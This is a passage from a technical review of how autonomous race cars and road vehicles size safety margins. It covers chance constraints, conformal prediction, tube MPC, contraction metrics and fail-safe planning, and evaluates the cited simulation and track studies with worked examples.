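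2. They calculate corrections that keep the car near it, using a *linear quadratic regulator*. This is a feedback law that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections.
3. They compute the trajectory again with margins based on the damped uncertainty. The solver may also change the strength of each correction by up to 10 per cent.

In the calculation, the feedback law corrects every error in proportion to its size, however large. A real car at the grip limit cannot do this because its tires have no force left for the correction. The calculated uncertainty is therefore too small wherever the plan leaves no grip in reserve.

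### What the margins cost on one sector

Gulisano and colleagues tested both methods in simulation on the Barcelona sector, with one slow and one fast turn, that they had used to map the grip limit. The margins held with a probability of 90 per cent at each point. The table shows how much time the margins added to the sector.

| Margin | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Track edges | 1.66% | 1.39% |
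| Grip | 0.79% | 0.66% |
| Both | 2.57% | 2.07% |

The margins add 0.08 to 0.31 seconds to a sector of about 12 seconds. Including feedback reduces this added time by 16 to 19 per cent. It also cut the total solver time from 128 seconds to 41, because the planner tracks one covariance matrix per grid point instead of several.

Together, the two margins add slightly more time than the sum of what each adds alone. With an edge margin, the car runs closer to the middle of the road and needs high cornering forces over a longer stretch of the fast turn, so the grip margin slows it over a longer distance. In the version without feedback, the car had to lift off the throttle in that turn.

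The time lost to the margin also rises faster than the probability suggests. Without feedback, raising the edge quantile from 0 to 3 increased the sector time from 12.135 to 13.162 seconds, or 8.5 per cent. That margin is 2.3 times as wide as the 90 per cent margin but added about five times as much time.

To check the version with feedback, Gulisano and colleagues simulated 100 runs with random starting errors and noise, once on the plan with no margin and once on the plan with margins. They report far fewer departures from the track with margins but give no count. The random errors came from the same distributions used to set the margins, and the same vehicle model produced both the plans and the runs. The test therefore confirms the approximations in the method but does not show that the assumed errors are realistic.

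### Two drivers in a simulator

*On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning* tested plans from the method without feedback with two drivers in a motion simulator. The margins used a quantile of 3 and let errors grow for 5.2 metres. Each driver practised for 30 to 40 laps, then drove the plans in random order without knowing which was which. The table compares median laps. Steering effort is the squared steering speed, added up over the lap.

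| Comparison | Measure | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip margin against no margin | Lap time | +1.85 s | −0.22 s |
| | Steering effort | −81% | −60% |
| Edge margin against grip margin | Lap time | +2.60 s | +1.98 s |
| | Steering effort | +38% | −34% |

The drivers found the line with the edge margin unnatural because it kept them near the middle of the road when they would normally cut the corner. Both drivers also drove some laps without a planned line, and these were slower than their laps on the planned line with no margin.

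The study tested only two drivers, for a few laps each on one day, and is presented as exploratory. The second driver's gain of 0.22 seconds is within the normal variation in his lap times. Ordinary drivers also tried the simulator but spun or left the track too often to complete enough valid laps, so the results apply only to people who can already drive near the limit.

The researchers set the study's confidence level at 99 per cent and tuned the assumed errors by trial and error to keep the margins from becoming too large. They then measured lap time and effort, but not how often a tyre reached its limit or a wheel crossed the edge.

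### Choosing between edge and grip margins

In both studies the grip margin added less time than the edge margin at the same stated probability, but this comparison depends on the errors the researchers assumed. The Barcelona study assumed that the car's position had a standard deviation of one metre at the start of each short calculation, so a 90 per cent margin was at least 1.28 metres at each edge. Jardali and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.38 metres on a full-size car at Las Vegas, after removing the constant offset. With an error of that size, the edge margin might add no more time than the grip margin.

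The grip margin may be too small, because neither Barcelona study treats the friction coefficient as uncertain, even though it contributed most to the back-off in the hand calculation.

The two margins cover different errors, so a planner for a real race needs both, in proportions set by measured errors. The grip margin is the better one to start with on a circuit with many tight corners, where narrowing the road adds the most time.

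### A thousand disturbed runs

In their 2026 study, Gulisano and colleagues applied a margin to grip but not to the track edges. They also allowed for errors in the car's resistance to turning, centre-of-mass height, weight distribution and drag. The simulated student racing car drove the same Barcelona sector, with a model predictive controller in place of the human driver.

The controller drove each plan 1,000 times. On every run, the simulation pushed and twisted the car for a tenth of a second in the middle of the slow turn, changed the four properties at random and added noise. The disturbances in a given run were the same for every plan, so the differences in the results come from the plans.

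| Plan | Runs within the grip criterion | Runs that finished | Median sector time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 11.1% | 98.4% | 10.50 |
| Margin for errors in the car's state | 34.5% | 100% | 10.62 |
| Margin for errors in the state and the car's properties | 58.5% | 100% | 10.67 |

A run met the grip criterion if neither axle stayed above a saturation ratio of 0.999 for longer than 0.1 seconds. Gulisano and colleagues describe the rise from 11.1 to 58.5 per cent as a roughly fivefold gain in safety, but the criterion does not measure crashes. A tyre can stay at its limit for a tenth of a second without loss of control. The plan with no margin holds both axles at the limit in the slow turn, so a car that followed it perfectly could miss the criterion. On the other plans, a car that reaches the limit while correcting an error may be using the margin as intended.

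The number of finished runs comes closer to measuring accidents. A run counted as unfinished if the car's sideslip angle exceeded about 29 degrees, if a tyre's slip angle exceeded about 17 degrees or if the car turned faster than 3 radians per second. The plan with no margin failed this test in 16 of 1,000 runs, and the plans with margins never failed it. Zero failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The test ignores the track edges, so a car that ran wide without spinning counted as finishing.

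If a spin loses 60 seconds, the 16 failures add an average of 0.96 seconds per run, while the smaller margin adds 0.12 seconds. The margin therefore reduces the average time if disturbances like these occur in more than about one pass in eight.

Both plans with margins were designed for a 90 per cent probability of meeting the grip criterion, but far fewer runs met it. The 90 per cent applies to each axle at each point, but a run had to meet the criterion on every axle at every point. The calculation also ignores the extra grip the controller uses to correct errors. Many runs reached the limit in the braking zone, before the push in the middle of the turn.

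The margin added little time because it slowed the car only where grip mattered. The plans with margins braked slightly earlier for the slow turn and were identical to the fastest plan from shortly after that turn to the end of the sector. The study uses one sector, a simplified vehicle model and a push at a single place. The friction coefficient is 1.15 in both the plans and the simulated car, so the study does not test what happens when the road has less grip than expected.

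### Why a penalty on sensitivity is not enough

Robotics researchers often make a plan more robust by penalising trajectories that react strongly to small errors, instead of tightening the plan's limits. Gulisano and colleagues argue that this does not suit minimum-time driving, because the fastest plan lies on the grip limit and the penalty only moves it to another point on that limit. The car might brake a little more and corner a little less, but the saturation ratio would still be 1, and a small loss of grip would still leave the car unable to follow the plan.

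As with a soft limit, the result depends on the penalty's weight. The solver leaves some grip unused only if this lowers the penalty by more than it adds to the driving time, so with a small weight the plan stays at the limit. A large weight can move the plan away from the limit, since slower driving is usually less sensitive to errors. But the weight does not correspond to any particular probability, whereas a chance constraint starts from a chosen one.

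### Where the stated probability can be wrong

The straight-line approximation makes the margin in the hand calculation slightly too small, because a 5 per cent loss of grip raises the saturation ratio by more than a 5 per cent gain lowers it. According to the exact formula, the car stays within the limit about 88 per cent of the time instead of 90. The discrepancy matters more at high confidence. With a quantile of 3, the car should exceed the limit 0.13 per cent of the time but does so about 0.7 per cent of the time, or about five times as often.

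Rare large errors are a greater risk, and a normal distribution underestimates how often they occur. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres on 99 per cent of passes by the track edge but 1.5 metres on the remaining 1 per cent. A margin of 1.33 metres then fails about once in 530 passes, compared with once in 200,000 if the standard deviation were always 0.3 metres.

Finally, the stated probability holds at each point and not over a whole lap.

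Some researchers avoid probabilities. Bongard and colleagues, for example, reserve enough grip to handle the largest error they consider possible. Others still use probabilities but make weaker assumptions about them.

### Limits on the whole run

A *joint chance constraint* caps the probability that any limit is violated during the whole run. The simplest way to satisfy it is to divide the permitted risk among the individual limits. This works because the chance that at least one limit is violated is never larger than the sum of their separate chances, even if the errors are related. Dividing a 1 per cent risk equally among 20 contacts gives the 0.99-metre margin from the earlier example.

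The planner can divide the risk unequally. If margins add the most time at five of the contacts, those five can share 0.8 per cent and the other fifteen the remaining 0.2 per cent. The margin then falls to 0.88 metres at those five and rises to 1.10 metres at the others.

*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies a joint constraint to driving among other road users. It represents the future as a tree of possible outcomes and adds up the probabilities of the branches on which the plan breaks a constraint. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the chance of hitting any of several obstacles, but only for each time step separately, so the risk over a whole manoeuvre can be larger than that limit.

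A joint constraint can also have the unwanted effect of making a controller abandon its task in some runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows this with a delivery task, in which the standard controller met the required probability and kept its average cost low by occasionally abandoning the delivery and otherwise taking a long but safe route. A racing controller could similarly take large risks on a few laps and drive the rest too cautiously.

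### Margins for an unknown distribution

If engineers know only the mean and standard deviation of an error, they can replace the normal quantile with √(p/(1 − p)), a factor that works for every distribution. For 90 per cent the factor is 3 instead of 1.28, and for 99 per cent it is 9.95 instead of 2.33. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the 99 per cent margin grows from 0.7 to 3 metres on each side, which is too wide for most tracks.

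A less cautious approach considers only distributions that resemble the recorded errors. Researchers often measure the resemblance with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. The limit must then hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded errors.

*DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to steer a car around obstacles. Its controller compares its predictions with what the car did and stores the recent errors, replacing the oldest with the newest as it drives. The paper simulates a car at 1:43 scale with random position errors of up to 5 millimetres, about 20 centimetres at full size. An otherwise similar controller with no margin collided in all 40 trials. With no position errors added, the new controller cleared the obstacles by 14 to 37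 millimetres (0.6 to 1.6 metres at full size), depending on its settings, while the controller with no margin cleared them by less than 4 millimetres.

The 40 collisions show that some margin was necessary, but a fixed margin of a centimetre or two might also have prevented them. Engineers must still choose the Wasserstein distance, which requires some of the judgement they would otherwise use to set the margin. *U-OBCA* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint when the positions and headings of both the vehicle and the obstacles are uncertain.

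A chance constraint also doesn't account for how far a car exceeds a limit. A car that crosses the track edge by 5 centimetres on 1 per cent of its passes satisfies the same constraint as one that crosses it by 2 metres equally often. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore limits the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss over a specified worst fraction of cases.

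For normally distributed errors, a CVaR constraint is equivalent to a stricter chance constraint. If the average of the worst 10 per cent of errors must stay within the edge, the margin is 1.75 standard deviations, the same as for a 96 per cent chance constraint. A 90 per cent chance constraint gives 1.28. The two methods differ more when large errors are common, because CVaR then requires a much wider margin. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses CVaR in a planner for traffic. The planner draws several possible futures and penalises the average amount by which the car comes too close to others in the worst of them.

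### Margins from recorded errors

*Conformal prediction* does not require normally distributed errors or a correct model. Suppose engineers have recorded a car's largest deviation from the plan on each of 100 laps. To find a margin that will hold for the whole next lap with 90 per cent probability, they multiply 101 by 0.9, round up to 91 and take the 91st smallest deviation. The only condition is that the new lap is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that it was equally likely to occur at any place among them.

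The number of laps limits the probability that the method can support. A 99 per cent margin requires at least 99 laps, and a 99.9 per cent margin requires at least 999. With only the minimum number of laps, the margin equals the largest recorded deviation.

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) tested the method on a simulated car-like vehicle that drove 5 to 20 per cent slower than its model predicted. They measured the largest deviation in 100 planning problems and used it as the margin between every new plan and the obstacles. The vehicle completed its tasks at least as often as the stated probability required, and more often than with plans that had no margin. As the margin grew, the planner more often failed to find a route. The method uses the same margin everywhere, so on a race track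 it would waste time in corners where the errors are small.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, apply conformal prediction to recorded city traffic. They took 300 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and let an existing planner choose a four-second trajectory in each. For half the drives, they compared the predicted distance to other road users with the distance the recorded traffic would have left. They used the differences to calculate a correction to subtract from future predicted distances.

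For a 90 per cent target, the correction was 1.43 metres when the planner predicted a single future. It fell to 0.03 metres when the planner used an already cautious prediction based on the CVaR of many possible futures. The share of trajectories that the method could certify as collision-free rose from 68.7 to 87.3 per cent. On the other half of the drives, the real distance was at least as large as the corrected one in 93.3 to 96.7 per cent of cases. A wrong prediction therefore requires a larger margin but does not invalidate the probability.

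The probability holds on average over all drives of the same kind, not for each city or situation. With a single predicted future, the correction was 0.15 metres for drives in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres for drives in Singapore. A correction from one city could therefore be far too small in another.

Racing has the same difficulty. Rain, new tyres or a faster plan make the next lap different from the recorded ones. If a team narrows its margin after measuring the errors, it also changes the plan it measured them on. Chang and Ahmed require engineers to fix the whole planning procedure before collecting the errors, so the team would have to measure them again after each change.

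Their probability also covers a single planned trajectory, while a real car replans many times a second and its choices affect what happens next. Chang and Ahmed used a simpler rule, without the correction, when their planner drove in 50 simulated scenarios. The car's smallest distance to others averaged 1.24 metres, against 1.22 for the original planner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

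## Sizing the margin from a bound on the error

*Robust* control assumes that disturbances never exceed a certain size and uses a margin that covers the worst of them, whereas a chance constraint allows the car to cross a limit sometimes. Engineers calculate how far such disturbances could push the car from its planned state while the controller corrects for them, then tighten each limit by the largest deviation toward it. If the assumption is correct, the car stays within its limits on every lap.

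### The worst case in one dimension

Let e be the car's sideways distance from its plan. A disturbance w pushes the car sideways at up to W metres per second, and the controller brings it back at a speed proportional to the error:

e′ = −ke + w, with |w| ≤ W

At a distance of W/k from its plan, the controller moves the car back at k × W/k = W, the fastest the disturbance can push it away. A car that starts on its plan therefore never strays further than W/k. If W is 0.3 metres per second and k is 1 per second, the margin is 0.3 metres.

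The error gets that large only if the disturbance pushes in one direction at full strength for several seconds, as a steady crosswind might. If the disturbance changed direction at random every tenth of a second, the error would have a standard deviation of only 0.07 metres, less than a quarter of the margin. A robust margin is therefore wider than necessary for disturbances that mostly cancel out.

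Doubling k halves the margin as long as the car responds immediately. The table compares this ideal case with a car that responds 0.2 seconds late.

| Feedback strength k (per second) | Margin with immediate response (metres) | Margin with 0.2-second delay (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.04 | No margin is enough |

The delayed controller corrects the error that the car had 0.2 seconds earlier. If the correction is strong, the car overshoots, and a disturbance that reverses at the wrong moments makes each swing larger. Above a strength of about 7.9 per second, the swings grow even without a disturbance. Wischnewski (2023), in *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing*, regards the actuators' response time as a fundamental limit on control near the edge of grip.

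Stronger feedback doesn't remove errors in the estimated position either. If the estimate is off by up to 0.1 metres, the margin has to be 0.1 metres wider, whatever the value of k.

The car also needs spare grip for its corrections. Steering changes the sideways acceleration, so a more realistic model treats both the disturbance and the correction as accelerations:

e″ = −ω²e − 2ωe′ + w

Here ω sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose w is at most 0.5 m/s², roughly the effect of losing 5 per cent of the grip on a road with a friction coefficient of 1. The error then stays within 0.5/ω², which is 0.5 metres for ω = 1 and 0.125 metres for ω = 2. But for any ω, the controller may need a correction of up to 1.27 times the largest disturbance, or 0.64 m/s², so the plan must leave about 6.5 per cent of the grip unused. That reserve would add about 0.13 seconds to the time through the 90-degree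 bend, while strips of 0.125 metres at both edges would add about 0.03 seconds.

### Tubes around the plan

The set of states that the car can reach under the assumed disturbances forms a *tube* around the planned trajectory. A *tube MPC* is an MPC controller that tightens its limits by the size of this tube. Wischnewski built one for the car of TUM's racing team, which won the first Indy Autonomous Challenge event in 2021. The controller treats the car as a point mass and leaves the steering, throttle and brakes to fast low-level controllers.

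1. The controller predicts the car's motion with a simplified linear model and assumes a fixed feedback law that corrects deviations.
2. For each step of the horizon, it calculates an ellipsoid that encloses all the states the car could reach. The feedback shrinks the ellipsoid and the disturbance enlarges it.
3. It tightens the limits on position by the reach of the ellipsoid towards each limit. It also tightens the limits on acceleration, because the feedback will need some of it.
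4. It solves an ordinary MPC problem with the tightened limits.

A limit of the form Hx ≤ g becomes Hp + √(HMHᵀ) ≤ g, where p is the planned state and M describes the shape of the ellipsoid that contains every error the assumed bound allows. The square root has the same form as the standard deviation in a probabilistic back-off, where the matrix instead describes the typical size of the errors.

*Tube model predictive control for an autonomous race car* (2022) reports that its controller violated the limits fewer times than an ordinary MPC controller or a linear quadratic regulator, at comparable lap times. With this controller, the car reached a speed of 265 kilometres per hour and an acceleration of 21 m/s² in a two-car race at Las Vegas.

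The simplest tube is *rigid*, with the same width along the whole horizon. In the one-dimensional example, the width would be W/k everywhere, even at the next step, when the car cannot yet have strayed that far. A *dynamic* tube starts at the car's measured position with no width and grows:

s(t) = (W/k)(1 − exp(−kt))

For W = 0.3 and k = 1, the tube extends 0.12 metres to each side after half a second, 0.19 after one second and 0.26 after two. The controller can therefore use nearly all the road and grip for its next command and keeps larger reserves for later ones.

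Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, write the same idea in steps:

sⱼ₊₁ = ρsⱼ + wⱼ

Here ρ is the fraction of an error that remains after one step, and wⱼ is the largest new error the step can add. Because wⱼ can depend on the planned speed and steering, the tube can shrink as well as grow. If W falls from 0.3 metres per second in a bend to 0.1 on the straight after it, the tube narrows from 0.3 to 0.17 metres within a second. The optimisation can also keep the tube narrow by selecting a slower or gentler plan.

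Sasfi, Zeilinger and Köhler (2022), in *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics*, compared rigid and dynamic tubes in a simulation of a drone flying between obstacles. The rigid tube was so wide that its controller could find a plan only after they halved the assumed uncertainty in the drone's mass and lengthened the horizon. That controller then flew the drone around the obstacles, while the controller with the dynamic tube found a route through a small gap. Each calculation took 55 milliseconds with the dynamic tube, 9 with the rigid tube and 4 with no tube. A coarser calculation of the tube's growth reduced the 55 milliseconds to 20.

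### Why a solution now guarantees one at the next step

An MPC controller must find a new plan every cycle. If the last plan ran exactly along the track edge and a gust has since pushed the car outwards, there may be no new plan that satisfies the limits. Köhler and colleagues note that an ordinary MPC controller with hard limits on the car's state may be unable to tolerate even a tiny disturbance. A controller is *recursively feasible* if a valid plan in one cycle guarantees that the next cycle has one too.

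The proof for tube MPC constructs such a plan. Suppose each step can add 0.1 metres of error and the feedback halves the remaining error at every step. The car follows the first plan for one step and is then 0.1 metres off it. The second plan starts from that position and steers back towards the first.

| Steps after the start of the first plan | Tube of the first plan (metres) | Second plan's distance from the first (metres) | Tube of the second plan (metres) |
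|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.150 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the tube of the first plan. The second plan and its tube therefore fit in the room the first plan left, so the second plan satisfies the tightened limits. The solver can always use this plan, though it may find a faster one.

The second plan also looks one step further ahead than the first, so the first plan must end in a state from which the car can continue safely, for example by stopping. In the simplest version of Sasfi and colleagues' method, the plan ends at rest or in another steady state, such as hovering for a drone. A racing car approaching a corner at full speed cannot reach such a state within two seconds. The guarantee also requires that the controller finds a valid plan at the start and that the real errors stay within the assumed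 bound.

### Contraction metrics

A single feedback strength k describes a car poorly, because the effect of steering depends on speed and on how close the tyres are to their peak. A *control contraction metric* replaces k with a matrix M(x) that depends on the car's state x and defines a distance between neighbouring states. Engineers look for a matrix M and a feedback law K for which this distance always shrinks at a rate of at least β:

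Ṁ + (A + BK)ᵀM + M(A + BK) ⪯ −2βM

A describes how a small deviation changes by itself, and B describes how the commands affect it. ⪯ means the inequality holds for a deviation in any direction. In one dimension, with constant M and A + BK = −k, the condition becomes k ≥ β. The method suits driving because it bounds the distance from any planned trajectory, including one that changes every cycle.

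The size of the tube, σ, then follows the equation

σ′ = −(β − L)σ + f(x, u)

where f is the largest disturbance possible in the present state with the present commands u, and L accounts for the way uncertainty weakens the feedback. Each limit h ≤ 0 becomes h + cσ ≤ 0, with a constant c that converts the size of the tube into the units of that limit. The one-dimensional example is the case with β = k, L = 0, f = W and c = 1.

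Computing M and K in advance took 10 minutes for the drone. According to Sasfi and colleagues, a simpler method based on one linear model would have tightened the drone's position limits by more than 100 metres at the end of the horizon.

### A tube for a racing car

Bongard and colleagues used this method in their flat-track controller, which assumes an error of at most 2.5 per cent in peak tyre force and disturbance forces of up to 150 newtons. On an 800-kilogram car, 150 newtons produces an acceleration of 0.19 m/s². No constant matrix satisfied the contraction condition, so M varies with the car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. During driving, the tube adds only one quantity, σ, to the nine that describe the car. The required cornering force has one of the largest effects on σ, so the tube widens most in hard corners.

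They tested the controller with and without the tube on a simulated lap of Yas Marina, following a raceline designed to push the car to its limits. The simulated errors were larger than the tube allowed for. The peak of the tyre curve was 5 per cent lower, the curve's other constants were also 5 per cent off, and constant forces of 200 newtons acted on the car lengthwise and sideways. In a separate test, the rear tyres lost half their grip along part of the first corner.

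| | Without a tube | With the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Lap with tyre and force errors | Exceeded the limits on position and acceleration | Exceeded no limits |
| Rear grip halved in the first corner | Spun and did not recover | Recovered quickly |
| Median solution time | 1.86 ms | 2.25 ms |
| 99th percentile of solution time | 3.81 ms | 3.46 ms |

Adding the tube made the typical calculation take 21 per cent longer but sped up the slowest ones, because the solver without a tube often ran into numerical problems at the limits.

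The controller with the tube handled tyre errors twice as large as those it was designed for, which Bongard and colleagues attribute to the caution built into the metric. In the grip test, the car was also going more slowly when it reached the slippery stretch, which by itself makes a spin less likely. A fixed grip reserve of a few per cent would have slowed it too. The study compares the tube only with no margin and gives no lap times, so it does not show whether a dynamic tube protects the car while losing less time than a well-chosen fixed margin.

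### Banked and sloping tracks

Slopes and banking on a track change the load on the tyres. If a 2.6 per cent slope levels out over 50 metres, a car travelling downhill at 50 metres per second presses on the road with an extra 13 per cent of its weight. Over a crest, it loses load in the same way. A controller that assumes a flat road misjudges the available grip in both cases.

In the second study, Bongard and colleagues kept the tube and gave the controller a model of these effects. They compared three versions in 20 simulated scenarios at Monza, each with different acceleration limits. The first ignored the shape of the road, the second included the steady effect of slope and banking, and the third also included the changes in load as the car follows the road up and down.

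The third version stayed stable at higher acceleration limits and had the smallest maximum distance from the planned path. The difference was clearest in the first Lesmo corner, where the road slopes down and levels out at the apex. The simpler versions predicted much less load on both axles there than the simulated car had. The median solution time was 3.3 or 3.4 milliseconds for all three versions, so the better model added almost no computing time.

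The reported runs all compare models of the road. They support using a more accurate prediction model, which could justify a smaller tube, but they do not measure the benefit of the tube because none compares the controller with and without it. The tube also holds back the same amount of acceleration whatever the load on the tyres. If tyre forces are uncertain by a fixed percentage, the error in newtons grows with the load, so this reserve is small relative to the error in a dip and large over a crest.

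The better model introduced an error by predicting that more throttle would press the rear tyres down and give them more cornering grip. On a real car, the suspension responds too slowly for this, and the extra throttle can spin the rear wheels. Bongard and colleagues therefore removed the throttle's effect on the car's acceleration from the model when the sideslip angle exceeds about 3.4 degrees. A bound on peak tyre force alone would not have covered this error.

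### How far the guarantee reaches

The mathematical guarantee depends first on the assumed bound. Bongard and colleagues chose a range for tyre force that is far narrower than the usual variation in grip around a race track or the loss of grip on the dust at Las Vegas in 2023. A wider bound would cover more of this variation but slow the car. In the one-dimensional example, the margin grows in proportion to W until no plan fits between the tightened limits. Sasfi and colleagues met this problem with the drone on the cluttered course, where they could allow for only 1 per cent uncertainty in its mass.

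The tube calculation is also approximate. To find the metric, Bongard and colleagues replaced the tyre curve with a straight line. Near the peak of the real curve, steering has almost no effect, so the feedback that should shrink the error fails. The tube reduces this risk by keeping the car away from the peak, but a disturbance larger than assumed can still push it there.

They also had to choose a low contraction rate to find any metric that covered all the states in the calculation. Since many of those states do not occur in practice, they determined the rate again from simulated trajectories, some of them extreme. This check can miss states that none of the trajectories reached. In the printed formulas, the contraction condition has β where that of Sasfi and colleagues has 2β, but the tube equation still uses the full β. If this is more than a difference in notation, the calculated tube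 shrinks twice as fast as the condition justifies.

Soft limits weaken the guarantee too, because they let the racing controllers exceed even the tightened limits. Wischnewski found that when real disturbances slightly exceed the assumed ones, the penalty can rise suddenly. The solver then takes longer, and the controller may issue large corrections that make the car less stable.

Other failures fall outside the bound. In a Las Vegas final before the one with the dusty overtake, TUM's car swerved at about 250 kilometres per hour to avoid an obstacle that did not exist. Steering back to the left overloaded the rear tyres, and the car spun. The tube controller's model included position and acceleration but not the rate of turning, where the spin first showed, so the controller countersteered too late.

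Wischnewski concludes that the theoretical guarantees do not carry over directly to the real car. He treats the assumed disturbance as a setting for how cautiously the car drives, and the documentation for his team's software, *Tube-MPC*, lists the bounds among the parameters that engineers adjust. On this view, the mathematics determines where along the plan the margin should be large or small, but engineers have to test whether it is wide enough.

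Other researchers try to measure the bound while the car drives. Sasfi and colleagues start with a range of possible values for an unknown quantity and discard those that could not have produced the measurements under any permitted disturbance. In the drone simulation, one measurement reduced the range for the mass by 42 per cent, and the drone could then fly through the smaller gap. The method assumes that the quantity is constant. A drone's mass is nearly constant, but grip changes from corner to corner, so a range learned in one corner could exclude the true value in the next.

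Wischnewski instead estimates from recent driving how large the errors usually get. A reliable estimate can take 30 to 60 seconds of data, in which a car at 70 metres per second covers 2 to 4 kilometres, so the estimate reacts too slowly to a patch of dust. He tested this estimate with the tube controller only in simulation. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) learns the unknown part of the model from data. Instead of using a fixed bound, it builds a tube that contains the whole true trajectory with a probability the engineer chooses. The result again depends on whether the statistical model fits the real errors.

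## Keeping a safe way out while driving fast

A margin in metres doesn't account for speed. If a car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so it is safe 10 metres from a wall. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres, so if it is 20 metres from the wall, no command can prevent the crash, even though it has twice the clearance. The proof for tube MPC accounts for this by requiring each plan to end in a state from which the car can continue safely. Other methods apply the test throughout the drive and let the car enter a state only if it would still have at least one safe manoeuvre.

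### States with a way out

A car approaching a wall at speed v has a way out as long as the remaining distance d satisfies

d ≥ v² / (2b)

where b is the greatest deceleration. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, call such a state *invariably safe*. Let F be the set of all collision-free states. A state is invariably safe if some way of driving keeps the car inside F at every later time. For the wall, F contains every state with d above zero, and the invariably safe states are the ones that also satisfy the inequality. A *backup manoeuvre*, here full braking, is the manoeuvre that brings the car to safety from such a state.

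In the run to the wall, the car reaches 20 metres per second with 25 metres left, exactly its stopping distance. It then brakes along the boundary of the safe states until it stops. The requirement to keep a way out therefore adds no time to this run if the software has an exact value for the braking power. On a race track, the backward pass that sets the braking points calculates a similar boundary, the highest speed at each point from which the car can still take every later corner on its path.

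The *time-to-react* is how long the car can continue its present plan and still have a safe way out. A car 50 metres from a wall, approaching at a steady 15 metres per second, needs 14.1 metres to stop, so its time-to-react is 2.4 seconds. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, it is 2.1 seconds.

Steering can keep a way out open for longer than braking can, because the time needed to move sideways does not grow with speed. Pek and Althoff assume braking at up to 4 m/s², sideways acceleration of up to 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car must start braking 28 metres before a stationary obstacle, but it can start to swerve into the next lane as late as 17 metres before it. The 17-metre figure is optimistic because it covers only the time to reach the lane, when the car would still be moving sideways at about 7.5 metres per second. The planner therefore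 has to compute the complete manoeuvre separately.

### Emergencies at the grip limit

An evasive manoeuvre uses the grip that a car leaves unused in normal driving. A car that uses 40 per cent of its grip for cornering can immediately brake with 92 per cent of it or turn much more sharply. At 95 per cent, it has only 31 per cent for braking and almost none for a tighter line. On a road with a friction coefficient of 1, the first car could stop from 20 metres per second within 21 metres and the second within 27, without either leaving its line. The difference is fairly small because slowing down reduces the cornering force and frees grip for the brakes.

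Subosits and Gerdes, in *From the Racetrack to the Road*, use racing to develop software for emergency driving. Their planner looks 10 seconds ahead and computes a new path and speed together, usually in 10 to 12 milliseconds. They tested it at Thunderhill with a driverless Audi TTS and left half a metre at the road edges for tracking error.

In one test, a car-sized obstacle suddenly blocked the racing line at the exit of a hairpin. The plan used a friction coefficient of 0.92, very near the car's true limit. The car had to pass more than its own width away from the original line, and it succeeded in every trial. It briefly stopped accelerating, which freed grip for cornering, so even a car at its friction limit can turn more sharply if it is speeding up.

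In the other test, the obstacle appeared about 100 metres ahead as the car crested a hill at motorway speed, shortly before a hairpin. The car straightened its path so that it could brake hard, then turned sharply around the obstacle. The manoeuvre took 0.93 seconds longer than the original plan. For safety, Subosits and Gerdes had limited the friction coefficient to 0.7, which kept about a quarter of the car's real grip in reserve. They also gave the software the obstacle's position, so the test involved no detection delay or error.

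### Fail-safe planning

Planners usually consider only the most likely movements of other road users. Pek and Althoff keep an optimistic plan of this kind but add an emergency plan, which they verify is safe for every legal movement those road users could make.

1. Any planner proposes an intended trajectory.
2. The software calculates the areas that other road users could occupy at each moment if they obey traffic law.
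3. It finds the time-to-react, the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those areas.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in an invariably safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place or a safe distance behind another car.
5. If this succeeds, the car may drive the intended trajectory as far as that point. Otherwise it continues on the last verified trajectory, including its emergency part.

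The car starts at a standstill, which is safe if it is allowed to stop there. In every later cycle, it has either a new verified trajectory or the rest of the old one, so it always has a verified plan.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series at up to 15 metres per second. In one, they deliberately used a dangerous planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side without reacting to obstacles. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy vehicle until the emergency plan took over and stopped it just short of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. It also swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement the software simulated.

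The car avoided a collision in every experiment. The highest sideways acceleration was 4.8 m/s², about half of what tyres can usually provide on dry asphalt, so the tests did not show whether the car could follow an emergency plan at the grip limit. The method does not itself account for tracking errors, so even the backup manoeuvre needs a separate margin, such as enlarged obstacles.

Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and checked the recordings afterwards to find out how often the system would intervene. On the drive with the most interventions, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.4 per cent. Of the 101 rejections, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver followed too closely. The other 54 were false alarms. If the checks were evenly spaced over a drive of average length, the rejections would add up to about 23 seconds in 23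 minutes.

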